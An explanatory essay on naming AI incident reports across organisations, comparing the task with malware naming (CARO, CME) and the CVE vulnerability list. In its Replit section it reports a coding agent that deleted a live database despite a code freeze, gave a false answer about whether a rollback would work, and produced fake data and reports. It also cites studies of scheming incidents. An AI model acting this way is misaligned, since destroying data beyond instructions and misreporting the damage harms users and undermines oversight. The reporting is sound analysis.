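# Can AI failure and incident reports share a common naming scheme across organisations?

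## Identifiers, names and categories

Several organisations collect public reports of failures by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots that give dangerous advice or software that deletes the wrong files. Each organisation gives its records its own titles, dates and numbers, and no common scheme connects them. Someone with reports from two organisations has to work out from the wording whether they describe the same event. A shared naming scheme would remove that work. Whether one is possible depends partly on institutions, but the first question is what the labels are meant to do, because "naming" covers several tasks and a scheme can do one well and another badly.

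Two research papers from May 2026 cite the same incident, a coding tool's deletion of a company's live database in July 2025, through different records. *SNARE* (2026), on coding tools that do more than their users asked, cites *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by a nonprofit. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), on how much of such a tool's decision an investigator can piece together afterwards, cites a record dated 19 July 2025 from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A program that compared the two reference lists would not detect the shared incident.

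Readers can just as easily mistake two events for one. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases in which a coding tool deleted a production database, the one behind a company's live service. These happened at SaaStr in July 2025, DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and PocketOS in April 2026. The name "AI coding tool deletes production database" fits all three.

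Researchers who pool reports have to decide for themselves which ones describe the same incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) grouped records from three public databases into 9,001 incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents reported on social media, merged clusters of posts that named the same product and the same type of action within 60 days if their texts were similar enough. According to the paper, this method can miss duplicates and can also merge separate incidents, so the true count could be higher or lower than the published one.

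### Four kinds of label

An identifier is a label, usually a number, that refers to exactly one thing and carries little or no information about it. A descriptive name is a phrase that gives a rough idea of a thing, and it may fit several things. A category is a group of different things that share a feature. A taxonomy is an organised set of categories with rules for sorting things into them. A severity score rates how bad a thing is on a scale.

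Hospitals use all four. A patient has a record number, a name, a diagnosis and a triage level, which ranks how urgently the patient needs care. Suppose that any two doctors at two hospitals would give the same patient the same diagnosis and triage level. If each hospital issues its own record numbers, neither can tell from the files whether the Maria Garcia it treated on Monday is the Maria Garcia the other admitted on Thursday. A single national patient number would solve that problem, even if the doctors disagreed about her diagnosis.

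Labels also differ in how likely new facts are to make them wrong. A descriptive name contains claims that may turn out to be false, and a category can change when an investigator finds a different cause. An identifier has no such content to correct, which is the main reason to keep it plain. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records built on this principle. Each record has a number made of the year and a serial, such as AIR-2025-0061. The curators may correct everything else in the record, but they never give the number to another event, and when they merge two records they keep the old number as an alias.

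Severity scores are the least stable, since they depend on who the assessor is and how much they know. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to rate incident reports, and warns that the models sometimes invent details and that their ratings tend to bunch together. Such errors make severity comparisons unreliable but don't affect the incident's ID number.

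### What a label can attach to

In computer security, people label both individual things and kinds of thing. A malware sample is one malicious file, while a malware family is a group of malicious programs that analysts judge to descend from the same code. Anyone can use a computer to check whether two samples are identical byte for byte, but deciding whether they belong to the same family takes judgement. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular piece of software that an attacker can use. A weakness is a kind of flaw, such as a failure to check the length of an input, that occurs in many products. Security specialists number individual vulnerabilities in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list and catalogue weaknesses in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

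An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm. Institutions disagree about whether a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, counts as an incident. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, reviewed the alternatives to "incident" that the founders of the AI Incident Database faced. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm, while "vulnerability" and "hazard" do not refer to events. The difference between a vulnerability and an event matters in practice because a vulnerable program stays available for anyone to examine, but an incident is over, so later investigators depend on logs and testimony.

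A failure mode is a recurring way of failing, such as running a command on the live system when the user meant the test system. It is a category that can apply to many incidents, roughly as one diagnosis can apply to many patients, so it needs no event number. In practice, incident numbers can also work partly as categories. The AI Incident Database, for example, calls an event a "variant" if it has the same causes, harms and AI system as one already on file. Its editors group variants under the first reported incident, so one incident number can cover several events.

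Many recent incidents involve AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or submitting forms. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, define an agent built on a language model as a program in which the model decides which tools to call and acts on the results. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it causes harm. Wang and colleagues therefore count an event as an agent incident only if the agent acted through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines incidents more broadly, as any event that involves the use of an agent and directly or indirectly causes harm.

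Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not want. A misalignment incident is an event in which this happens without an attacker tricking the system. The broader category of no-adversary failures covers any failure that no attacker triggered, including plain mistakes. Of 72 agent incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected, 62 had no attacker.

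*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, uses "misalignment" broadly, for many ways an agent can depart from what the developer asked. One category covers output that contradicts something settled earlier in the conversation, whether the agent lost track of the earlier turns or never consulted them. The labelling rules forbid guesses about the agent's internal state, which makes the label easier to apply because a reader needs only the transcript. But the rules also mean that a session labelled "misalignment" may involve nothing that most safety researchers would recognise as a system pursuing the wrong goal.

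### The Replit deletion

Incident 1152 shows that one event can be given many labels. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was to change the live system, but the agent deleted the production database. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped the data of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July saying that the rollback had worked after all. Lemkin also complained of fake data and fake reports, including a database of 4,000 fictional people.

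The event has at least three identifiers. The AI Incident Database and the OECD each gave it a number, and Kumar and colleagues list it as AIR-2025-0061. The titles and dates also differ. The AI Incident Database's title describes the agent executing "unauthorized destructive commands", and its record is dated 18 July. The OECD's record, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), is dated 19 July. A program that matched records by exact title or exact date would not link these two records.

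The OECD's entry lists the kinds of harm as "Economic/Property" and "Reputational". Its explanation, which an AI system wrote, calls the data loss permanent, but the rollback succeeded. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* has a separate severity grade for damage that a quick revert can undo, so an assessor using that scale would probably have graded the deletion differently before and after Lemkin tried the rollback. Lemkin had also asked the agent itself to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, which illustrates how much a severity rating depends on who assigns it.

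Labels for the same incident can differ on the kind of behaviour involved. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of agent risks from a software security project, gives the "Replit meltdown" as its example of "Rogue Agents", a heading it associates with misalignment and concealment. In the AI Incident Database, a machine classifier filed the same event under "lack of capability or robustness" and marked it unintentional. The right label depends largely on why the agent gave a false answer about the rollback. Fortune reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made the answer up or not known what recovery options existed. Concealing damage and not knowing the platform call for different remedies, and the public record does not establish which happened here.

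The suspected cause is a separate matter, and there is some experimental evidence about it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had been working in development when it deleted data from production, and the company responded by separating the development and production databases. Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database could account for the loss. They built an offline copy of the situation in which the user asked for a repair to a broken search function, the system prompt declared a code freeze, and the software's tests ran on the production database. An agent that ran the tests to check its repair wiped 1,206 records. The control differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a shared database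 is enough to produce such a loss without any hostile or deceptive intent. It does not establish what happened at Replit, because the researchers had neither the company's logs nor the original session.

| What the label describes | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Incident 1152 | AI Incident Database |
| The event | Record of 19 July 2025 | OECD |
| The event | AIR-2025-0061 | Kumar and colleagues |
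| Kind of behaviour | Rogue agents | Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
| Kind of behaviour | Lack of capability or robustness | AI Incident Database |
| Kind of harm | Economic/property; reputational | OECD |
| Degree of autonomy | Semi-autonomous | Kumar and colleagues |
| Suspected cause | Development work shared the live database | Wang and colleagues |

The three event labels are compatible, and a crosswalk (a table that matches entries in one scheme to entries in another) would be enough to connect them. A crosswalk cannot reconcile the two behaviour labels, because they are based on different interpretations of what the agent did.

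### What a scheme has to settle

The designers of a naming scheme must first decide what it labels. If a single code covered the event, the behaviour, the harm and the cause, they would have to revise it whenever opinion changed about any of them.

The designer must also decide how much a single incident record should cover. Replit's agent deleted records, produced fake data and gave a false answer about recovery, and by Lemkin's account it broke a code freeze again on 20 July. An editor could file these events as one incident or as four. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) puts the losses of multiple developers into one record, although each loss resembles the Replit case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved how to decide when a single incident begins and ends, and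 how to count harm that one model causes across many separate deployments.

Who assigns the labels also matters. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, with software adding some of the categories. The OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles supplied by a news-tracking service. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the monitor's four-day processing window probably splits single incidents into several entries, since the press may return to an event months later. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem of the Replit incident. Replit was better placed than any of these groups to know what its agent had done, but a company that classifies its own failures has an obvious interest in the result.

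Finally, people use labels for different purposes. Sidhu and colleagues separate taxonomies that sort incidents by cause from those that sort by harm, and argue that one repository can hold both because people use them to answer different questions. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) describes the Replit case in terms useful to an insurer, covering the production data loss, the misleading recovery information, and the prompts, execution traces and approvals that a claim would require as evidence. An engineer at another company would care more about the shared database. A researcher counting incidents needs only some assurance that the deletion is counted once.

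## Why antivirus companies kept different names for the same malware

Antivirus companies faced this problem decades before AI developers did, and in an easier form, because they could keep copies of the malicious files. Yet different companies' products gave the same program different names. In 1991, researchers drew up a convention for naming malware. One of them, Vesselin Bontchev, reported in *Current status of the CARO malware naming scheme* (2005) that the convention was the most widely used in the industry, but that no product followed it completely.

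Bontchev tells of a user who ran several scanners on one computer, each of which had its own name for the same virus: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She thought she had five viruses. When she removed one and the other scanners stopped reporting the rest, she decided that those had gone into hiding.

### The CARO scheme

The convention came from the Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO), an informal group of specialists. Its naming committee consisted of Bontchev, Friðrik Skúlason and Alan Solomon. They decided to group malware into families by code similarity, because programs with similar code usually need similar methods of detection and removal. A developer who knew the family of a new virus could often reuse earlier work.

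The 1991 format, which the German antivirus company G DATA reproduced in a guide to detection names, started with the family, followed by subgroups and variants. Later revisions put a type and a platform in front. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, quotes the full revised pattern. It is `type://platform/family.variant@modifiers!comment`, leaving out two parts that analysts had largely stopped using.

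Microsoft's name for a worm that spread in January 2006, `Win32/Mywife.E@mm!CME-24`, has most of these parts.

| Part | In this name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Left out | What sort of malware it is, such as a virus or a backdoor |
| Platform | Win32 | It runs on 32-bit Windows |
| Family | Mywife | Analysts judged its code similar to that of other Mywife programs |
| Variant | E | It is the fifth member of the family, in order of discovery |
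| Modifier | @mm | It mails itself to every address it can find |
| Comment | CME-24 | Anything the company wants to add, here a number from another scheme |

Bontchev's naming rules permit ten malware types, and a program that fits several is assigned the worst. "Worm" is excluded because researchers defined it in at least three incompatible ways. For exploits, programs that take advantage of a known software flaw, he recommends using the flaw's CVE number as the family name. Under his rules, analysts should not name a family after a company, a living person or the place where someone found it. They should also avoid its activation date, since the next variant may use another date.

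Companies kept the general idea of CARO's naming scheme but changed the details. Microsoft named one 2006 malware program `TrojanDownloader:Win32/Clagger.C!CME-934`. The type was not on CARO's list, and Microsoft used a colon where CARO used a colon and two slashes. Trend Micro used "worm" as a type, although CARO did not. G DATA's guide compares the naming formats of eleven companies, and no two are the same.

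A computer could easily rearrange the parts of a name, so these differences in format matter little. The harder problem is that the scheme specifies how to build a name but not which name a given program should have. Bontchev gives the example of a virus that one scanner calls Win32/MyDoom.BQ and another calls Win32/MyDoom.ED. Both names comply with the scheme, which provides no way to decide which is right.

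### Why the companies could not settle on one name

For some years the CARO committee decided such cases itself. It met at antivirus conferences and chose a name for every known malicious program. According to Bontchev, this was humanly possible up to about 10,000 programs. By 2005 he put the total at nearly 250,000 and said any count would be off by tens of thousands. More than 5,000 new programs often appeared in a single month.

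At that rate, companies put their effort into detection. Laboratory staff could learn fairly quickly how to make a product detect a new program, but naming it correctly required close analysis and detailed knowledge of thousands of other programs, and most staff lacked that skill. Mistakes were also hard to correct. By the time anyone noticed a wrong name, the company might have used it in press releases and printed manuals, and a new name would confuse customers who had learned the old one.

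Before naming a program, an analyst has to check whether someone else has already named it. For macro viruses, which live inside documents such as Word files, researchers had a good tool that computed identifying data for each virus. They posted this data to a mailing list so that others could look up a virus without having a copy. Nothing as reliable existed for other malware, partly because malware writers often compress their programs, sometimes several times, which makes the same program look completely different from the outside.

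The alternative was a reference collection of all known malware, with expert staff to look up names. Bontchev thought this was unachievable. The staff had to be independent, but nearly everyone with the necessary skill already worked for an antivirus company. Access was also a problem, because if the curators gave samples to anyone who asked, the collection would soon reach virus writers. If they gave samples only to companies they trusted, those companies could start work on a rival's discovery before the rival had received a name for it.

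Nobody could force companies to comply, either. Bontchev describes CARO as a group of friends, many of whom could not impose a name even on their own employers.

By his account, most of the confusion concerned variants. New families were fairly rare, so companies that wanted to coordinate had time to do so. But new variants could appear several times a day, and if a company missed one, or saw two in a different order, its labels would no longer match the others' from then on. CRN's *New Worm-Naming Scheme Aims To Cut Confusion* reports that Symantec, McAfee, F-Secure and Sophos labelled the same new version of the Sober worm Q, R, S and O respectively.

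### Where one family ends and another begins

With better tools, companies might have assigned the same variant letters. Agreeing on family names is a different problem, because analysts can know all the facts about two programs and still disagree about whether they are related.

Bontchev offers a numerical test. The analyst counts the short sequences of code, about 12 to 16 bytes long, that two programs have in common. If the programs contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ such sequences and share *s* of them, the score is roughly

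½ (*s*/*n*₁ + *s*/*n*₂).

Two programs belong to the same family if their score is above a limit, which Bontchev says is usually between 0.5 and 0.6. Unrelated programs usually score 0.05 or less, so most cases are easy. But suppose someone copies an entire old program and adds nine times as much new code. The shared sequences make up all of the old program and a tenth of the new one, which gives a score of about 0.55. An analyst with a limit of 0.5 would put both programs in one family, but an analyst with a limit of 0.6 would start a new family.

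Other steps also call for judgement. The analyst must first unpack the code and leave out any stored data, which usually takes manual work. If the programs infect files in fundamentally different ways, they go into separate families whatever their score. Two programs that fail the test can still share a family if both are related to a third, so a company that has never seen the third program can group them differently from one that has, even if both apply the rules perfectly.

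Companies also do not all use the same criterion for grouping malware into families. Microsoft currently defines a family by common characteristics, which can include the same authors. Bontchev's rules classify malware by its code, and a different author is not enough to justify a new family.

### Common Malware Enumeration

Companies that cannot agree on a name for a piece of malware may still be able to share an identifying number. Virus Bulletin's *Synchronized malware identification for the new year* (2004) reported plans for a numbering system called Common Malware Enumeration (CME), announced in a letter from the US Department of Homeland Security, Symantec, Microsoft, McAfee and Trend Micro. US-CERT, the department's computer emergency team, sponsored the system. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government and already managed the CVE list, operated it. Companies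 could keep their own names. According to MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration Initiative Press Q&A*, participation was voluntary, and MITRE only asked companies to quote the CME number as well.

The identifiers had the form CME-N, where N was at first a number from 1 to 999. MITRE left out the date because users had drawn wrong conclusions from the year in CVE numbers. The server picked numbers at random so that nobody could guess the next one and claim it early.

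*The CME Process* (Beck, 2006) describes how a threat got its number. MITRE covered only malware that put many users at risk, attracted wide press coverage or was likely to cause confusion. To request a number, a member company uploaded a sample to a secure server. If nobody had made a request in the previous two hours, the server issued a number at once and notified the other members. Otherwise it withheld the number and listed the recent requests, and the members compared samples. If the new sample matched an earlier one, it got the same number. If not, the company could override the hold and get a new number.

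The members also had written rules for what counted as one threat. A number covered all the malicious files in an outbreak, including those that a worm downloaded later, but not files that its author put online more than 48 hours after the outbreak began. Any difference in the code, even of one byte, required a new number, but a different method of packing or email subject lines that the worm generated at random did not. MITRE could also give one number to a group of programs if none of them warranted its own, as it did with CME-540, which covered dozens of programs that exploited the same Windows flaw.

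MITRE's numbers could clear up confusion that the companies' names made worse. MITRE gave two related programs the numbers CME-482 and CME-762 on 14 August 2006, according to its *News & Events (2006 Archive)* (2006). Microsoft called the first Graweg.A and the second Graweg.B, Fortinet reversed the two names, and Symantec called both programs Wargbot. Anyone who matched Microsoft's reports to Fortinet's by name would have confused the two programs.

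Critics doubted from the start that the numbers would arrive in time. Seltzer (2005), in *No Solution at Hand for the Malware Naming Mess*, pointed out that malware appears unannounced, and that several companies receive copies at once and may disagree about what they have. He also thought researchers would not give up the glory of naming their discoveries. In his view, a successful numbering system would make it easier to see which companies reacted fastest, and the largest ones might not welcome that.

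Symantec's Vincent Weafer conceded that a number might not exist for the first hours or even days of an outbreak, but he expected it to be a useful reference for years afterwards (Roberts, 2005, *US-CERT Malware Naming Plan Faces Obstacles*). A manager at Bank of America, which ran several antivirus products at once, thought the numbers might help the bank's operations staff.

Another complaint was easy to resolve. Schneier (2005), in *CME in Practice*, called the system essentially worthless because its entries did not link to the antivirus companies' own descriptions. MITRE added the links later the same month.

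### The worm with at least 17 names

The worm that Microsoft called Mywife.E was the system's best-known test. *The Nyxem Email Virus*, by Moore and Shannon, estimates that it infected between 469,507 and 946,835 computers from 15 January to 1 February 2006. On the third day of each month, beginning in February, the worm overwrote documents, spreadsheets and other files on infected machines. Moore and Shannon count at least 17 names for it in active use. The table shows eight, most of them from Seltzer's *CME Malware Naming System Never Had a Chance* (2006).

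| Company | Name for the worm |
|---|---|
| McAfee | W32/MyWife.d@MM |
| Microsoft | Win32/Mywife.E@mm!CME-24 |
| Sophos | W32/Nyxem-D |
| Kaspersky | Nyxem.e |
| Symantec | W32.Blackmal.E@mm |
| Computer Associates | Win32/Blackmal.F |
| Panda | W32/Tearec.A.worm |
| Trend Micro | WORM_GREW.A |

Antivirus companies gave the same worm different family names, and those that used the same family name gave it different variant letters. According to the Taipei Times (2006), some customers might misjudge whether they were protected against "Nyxem.D" because their vendor used the letter E, and others might call the support desk about "Kama Sutra" without realising that their product already blocked the worm as "Kapser".

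The two best-known names came from outside the antivirus companies. WeLiveSecurity's *the great anti virus conspiracy* (2006) attributes "Kama Sutra" to the media and "Blackworm" to a task force drawn from two security mailing lists.

MITRE assigned CME-24 on 24 January. The worm's spread had peaked in most countries between 16 and 18 January, so the number came about a week too late to help then. But it came ten days before the worm first destroyed any files, so people had time to start using it. BBC News and Le Monde printed it, and WeLiveSecurity found it useful for talking to customers of other companies. Uptake was still patchy. MITRE's Desiree Beck told The Register (2006) that CME-24 was "very functional but it's not very sexy". The same outlet reported that India's computer emergency team left the number out of renewed warnings in March, although India had more infections than any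 other country.

Seltzer thought CME-24 was an exception because the worm waited before doing its damage, while most outbreaks were over too quickly for a number to matter. He also reported that Alan Solomon, one of the designers of the CARO scheme, thought CME had merely added another name.

MITRE issued only 39 numbers in total, the last in January 2007 (Seltzer, 2008, *CME RIP*). At the rate Bontchev gave, more than 100,000 new malicious programs would have appeared between the server's opening in April 2005 and that last number. MITRE explained that attackers had shifted in late 2006 from worldwide outbreaks to more local and targeted attacks, so the public had much less need for common identifiers. It closed the project and moved the work to a scheme for describing the attributes of malware.

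This explanation is plausible for the public, and Seltzer broadly agreed with it. It does not apply to the researchers and security staff who still had to compare reports from different companies.

### More than a difference in wording

In 2011 Maggi, Bellini and colleagues, in *Finding Non-trivial Malware Naming Inconsistencies*, measured how far that comparison was possible. They collected the names that Microsoft, Kaspersky, Antiy and Avast gave to 98,798 malware samples in September 2010. They split each name into parts such as type, family and version to work out which samples each company had grouped together. If Microsoft and Kaspersky put the same samples in a group, the researchers treated them as consistent, even if the companies gave the group different names.

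The researchers looked for two kinds of inconsistency in how companies group malware samples. Suppose one company puts samples 1 and 2 in one group and samples 3 and 4 in another. If a second company puts all four together, its groups are only broader, which the researchers call a weak inconsistency. If the second company instead pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, neither company's groups fit inside the other's. This is a strong inconsistency, and no crosswalk can translate between the two sets of names.

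On average, the samples in one company's group were spread over two to five groups at another company. Antiy and Kaspersky agreed most. Strong inconsistencies were less common than consistent groupings, but even after the researchers ignored overlaps of less than 40%, they involved an average of 18 to 54 groups, depending on the pair of companies. In one example, Kaspersky put 50 samples in a single group, while Microsoft spread them over eight groups, including worms, trojans and password stealers, and did not detect some of them as malicious at all.

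Maggi and colleagues found that merging groups until the two companies matched could make matters worse. When they traced a group from one company to the other and back, it often picked up more groups on the way. As part of the background, they note that malware writers had begun to use ready-made kits and steal code from one another, so one program could descend from several families.

The study covers only four companies on a single date. The names came from VirusTotal, which runs a file through many scanners, and those scanners can behave differently from the versions customers install. Neither limitation is likely to explain inconsistencies this large.

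### File hashes

Maggi and colleagues could compare the companies only because they had a separate way to identify each sample, by its hash. A hash is a fingerprint that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same string, and in practice two different files never produce the same one. Two companies can therefore confirm that they have the same sample by comparing hashes, without a committee or a registry, and without sending each other the file.

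The drawback is that changing a single byte produces a completely different hash. G DATA's guide lists packed and unpacked forms of one malicious script, and their hashes have nothing in common. Under CME's rules, both forms would have had the same number. Some viruses alter their own code each time they spread, so every infected computer may hold a file with a new hash. Hashes identify files very well, but a person or another program still has to decide which files are the same malware.

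A hash also needs a fixed piece of data. The Slammer worm of 2003 travelled in a single network packet, and under CME's rules nobody could have numbered it until someone captured that packet. An AI incident has no contents to hash, and although investigators could hash a log or a transcript, two organisations that learned of the incident separately would rarely have identical copies.

### Naming today

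Antivirus companies still use names in the CARO style. Microsoft says it follows the scheme, although its list of types includes "Worm" and many others that CARO never approved. Microsoft also acknowledges that companies sometimes use different names for the same malware family.

Some parts of malware names no longer mean what they did in 1991. According to G DATA, the variant is now mostly a counter for a company's detection signatures, which are the patterns its scanner searches for, and some products generate the variant automatically from the file. An apparent family name may be a placeholder. "Agent" usually means that the family is unknown or unimportant, and McAfee's "Artemis" refers to the technology that detected the file.

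When several companies use the same name, they may not have chosen it independently, because many antivirus products contain another company's scanning engine. G DATA shows a file to which at least six scanners on VirusTotal gave the same name, including the variant, because they all ran Bitdefender's engine. It advises readers to count such matching results as one detection.

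## How software vulnerabilities came to share one numbering system

In the 1990s, companies that sold security products used different names for the same software vulnerabilities, as antivirus companies did for malware. A well-known flaw in phf, a phone-book program for web servers, let strangers run commands on the server. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists the names that twelve organisations had for it in 1998. Cisco used "HTTP-cgi-phf", IBM used "ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1" and Purdue University's security centre used "http_escshellcmd". The Bugtraq mailing list used "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". Four of the twelve names do not contain "phf", so a search for that word would have missed them.

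In 1999 the flaw got a number, CVE-1999-0067, which all twelve organisations could quote beside their own names for it. The number comes from the CVE list, which MITRE launched in September of that year. The security industry still relies on the list, despite problems since 2025 with its funding and the quality of its records.

### Listing before classifying

MITRE encountered the problem while protecting its own network with products from several companies. It used scanners, which check computers for known flaws, and intrusion detection systems, which watch for signs of an attack, but its staff could not match one product's output to another's. For flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, the CyberCop scanner ran 13 tests, while the X-Force database had 20 entries and the INFILSEC database had four. For all 13 tests, CyberCop's documentation cited the same six advisories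 from CERT, the computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Nobody could tell from these sources how many NFS flaws there were.

In January 1999, two MITRE employees, Mann and Christey, proposed a solution in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, a paper they presented at a workshop at Purdue. They argued that security specialists should list the known vulnerabilities first and classify them later.

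Mann and Christey started from MITRE's immediate need for its tools to work together. Several groups were developing taxonomies of vulnerabilities, but none had won general agreement, and Mann and Christey did not expect that to change soon. People built their databases for different purposes. A scanner company made an entry for each test its product ran, and an intrusion detection company made one for each attack pattern. A researcher might define a vulnerability as a programming fault, which left no good place in the database for a sound program that someone had configured badly.

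Mann and Christey found a precedent in chemistry for listing vulnerabilities before agreeing how to classify them. Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, and chemists used a plain list for more than 80 years without agreeing how to arrange it, until Mendeleev's periodic table appeared in 1869. Mann and Christey thought the list might even have made the table possible, because it allowed chemists to communicate. They also expected to revise their own list, just as zoologists once counted the grizzly, the Kodiak bear and the brown bear as separate species but now treat them as one.

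The historical claim is speculative, but the proposal does not depend on it. MITRE could use a list of vulnerabilities to connect its tools even if nobody ever found a way to organise vulnerabilities as the periodic table organises the elements.

Other specialists had reached a similar view of taxonomies. In May 1999 Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue, told the group reviewing MITRE's list that nobody yet understood vulnerabilities well enough to classify them unambiguously. Without more research, he said, an enumeration was "about the best we can hope for". *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) reports that he had opened the workshop four months earlier by urging his colleagues to adopt common names, as the antivirus industry did. Bontchev's account of the CARO scheme shows that antivirus companies were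 a poor model.

### What the list left out

Mann and Christey wanted each entry to have a unique name and a description, with just enough detail to distinguish it from other entries, because any further field would give people something else to disagree about. They had learned this when they tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected. Listing every version and patch was far too much work, and the alternative was to sort everything into about four broad platforms. They gave up on precision for the time being, and doubted that a whole industry could agree on a question that one organisation had failed to settle.

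They called the list a "logical bridge". It would only connect databases, so each owner could keep defining and describing vulnerabilities in whatever way suited their database's users.

A shared list of vulnerabilities needs a rule for what counts as one entry. A single entry for "buffer overflow", in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, would cover thousands of separate mistakes. At the other extreme, every faulty line in every version of every program could have its own entry. Mann and Christey chose a level in between, based on what existing products did. By their account, companies used different names for vulnerabilities but roughly agreed on what counted as one. Most scanners and intrusion detection systems already had an entry for the phf flaw, for example, and one for guessing NFS file handles, the codes that grant access to shared files.

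### The arithmetic of a shared list

Suppose that *n* organisations have their own databases and want to translate between all of them. Each database needs a mapping to the other *n* − 1. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of mappings is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The twelve organisations with names for the phf flaw would have needed 66 mappings (12 × 11 / 2) to connect every pair of their databases. With a shared list, they would need 12, one from each database to the list. A thirteenth organisation would add 12 mappings without the list and one with it. Mappings also need updating whenever the databases change, so having fewer of them saves work for as long as the databases exist.

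Mann and Christey tried this out on four NFS flaws.

| Entry in the trial list | CyberCop test | X-Force entry | CERT advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFS file handle guessing | 7009 | 77 | Part of CA-91.21 |
| NFS pcnfsd | 6004 | 415 | CA-96.08 |
| NFS world export | 7002 | 798 | None |
| NFS export list over 256 characters | 7013 | 503 | Part of CA-94.02 |

The third row shows that CyberCop's test 7002 and X-Force's entry 798 concern the same flaw, even if nobody has compared the two products. The first row shows that CERT's advisory covers the flaw listed in X-Force's entry 77 and other flaws.

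Mann and Christey acknowledged that linking databases through a shared list can lose information. Entries in two databases may each partly overlap the same entry in the list without overlapping each other. Comparing the two entries directly would show whether they overlap. Mann and Christey accepted this loss because the only alternative was to maintain a separate mapping between every pair of databases, which nobody was doing.

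By 28 April 1999 MITRE had a draft list of 663 vulnerabilities, compiled from sources including six scanners, an intrusion detection system, a public database and a hacker site. The list let MITRE compare products directly. One tool covered 197 of the 663 entries, or 30%, and another covered 270, or 41%. CERT's advisories covered 14%. Baker and colleagues write that such comparisons had previously been extremely difficult and slow.

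### The editorial board and its critics

Mann and Christey had warned that the list would also have to be politically acceptable. Companies made money from information about vulnerabilities, and the owner of X-Force, one of the most complete databases, held the copyright and restricted distribution. Mann and Christey suggested that a consortium run the list and that a neutral authority might have to settle conflicts.

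MITRE set up an editorial board in May 1999. By September it had 23 members, including people from Cisco, IBM, CERT, several universities and several rival security companies. They voted on each proposed entry, called a candidate, and could accept it, reject it or ask for changes. MITRE published the discussions. In one vote, on a flaw in a remote login program, four members accepted the candidate, four wanted changes and three had no opinion (CVE Program, 2000). Adam Shostack, a security consultant and one of the four who wanted changes, commented that there was not enough detail to accept it.

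The public list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries. MITRE promoted it at a security conference, from a stand staffed by employees of competing companies.

Some people in the industry were unconvinced by CVE. In October, Marcus Ranum, chief executive of the intrusion detection company Network Flight Recorder, wrote on the Firewall Wizards mailing list that he liked the idea of common terms but disliked the numbers. In his experience, when designers replaced readable text with codes, "usability goes into the toilet". He would have to add more than 500 of his product's alerts to the CVE list, and did not intend to unless customers demanded it. He also asked what would happen if a company knew of a flaw and did not want to tell its competitors. His company had a representative on the board, but he was surprised to see the company named in a press release. Bill Royds (1999), replying to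 Ranum, noted that no board member was simply a user of security products.

Ted Doty (1999), of Internet Security Systems, the company behind X-Force, said CVE would not soon replace the company's own database. His customers liked to sort flaws, for instance to see all the high-risk ones affecting a particular operating system, and CVE could not do that. But he considered a common tag "a pretty decent win", and his company was already adding CVE numbers to its scanner so that customers could search for them.

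Doty wanted to add the number to his own database, which was all that Mann and Christey had proposed. The discussion's heading was misleading, since CVE was not a taxonomy. Anton Aylward (1999), a security consultant, suggested calling it a "concordance", the word for a book that shows where the same terms occur in different versions of the Bible. Shostack (1999), who sat on the board but was speaking only for himself, welcomed the description.

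### How the numbers spread

MITRE let companies keep their own names for vulnerabilities. A product was "CVE-compatible" if customers could search it by CVE number and see the numbers in its output, and if the company documented this and made a good-faith effort to keep its mapping to CVE numbers accurate. Martin and colleagues report that in October 1999, 15 products were compatible or meant to become so. The figure doubled within six months and reached 81 by May 2002. Shostack later quoted an email to the board that put the figure at over 230 products from more than 140 organisations.

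These figures overstate actual use, because a company could join the list by saying it intended to use the numbering system. Only 53 of the 230 had passed MITRE's formal evaluation. Still, companies evidently saw some advantage in being listed.

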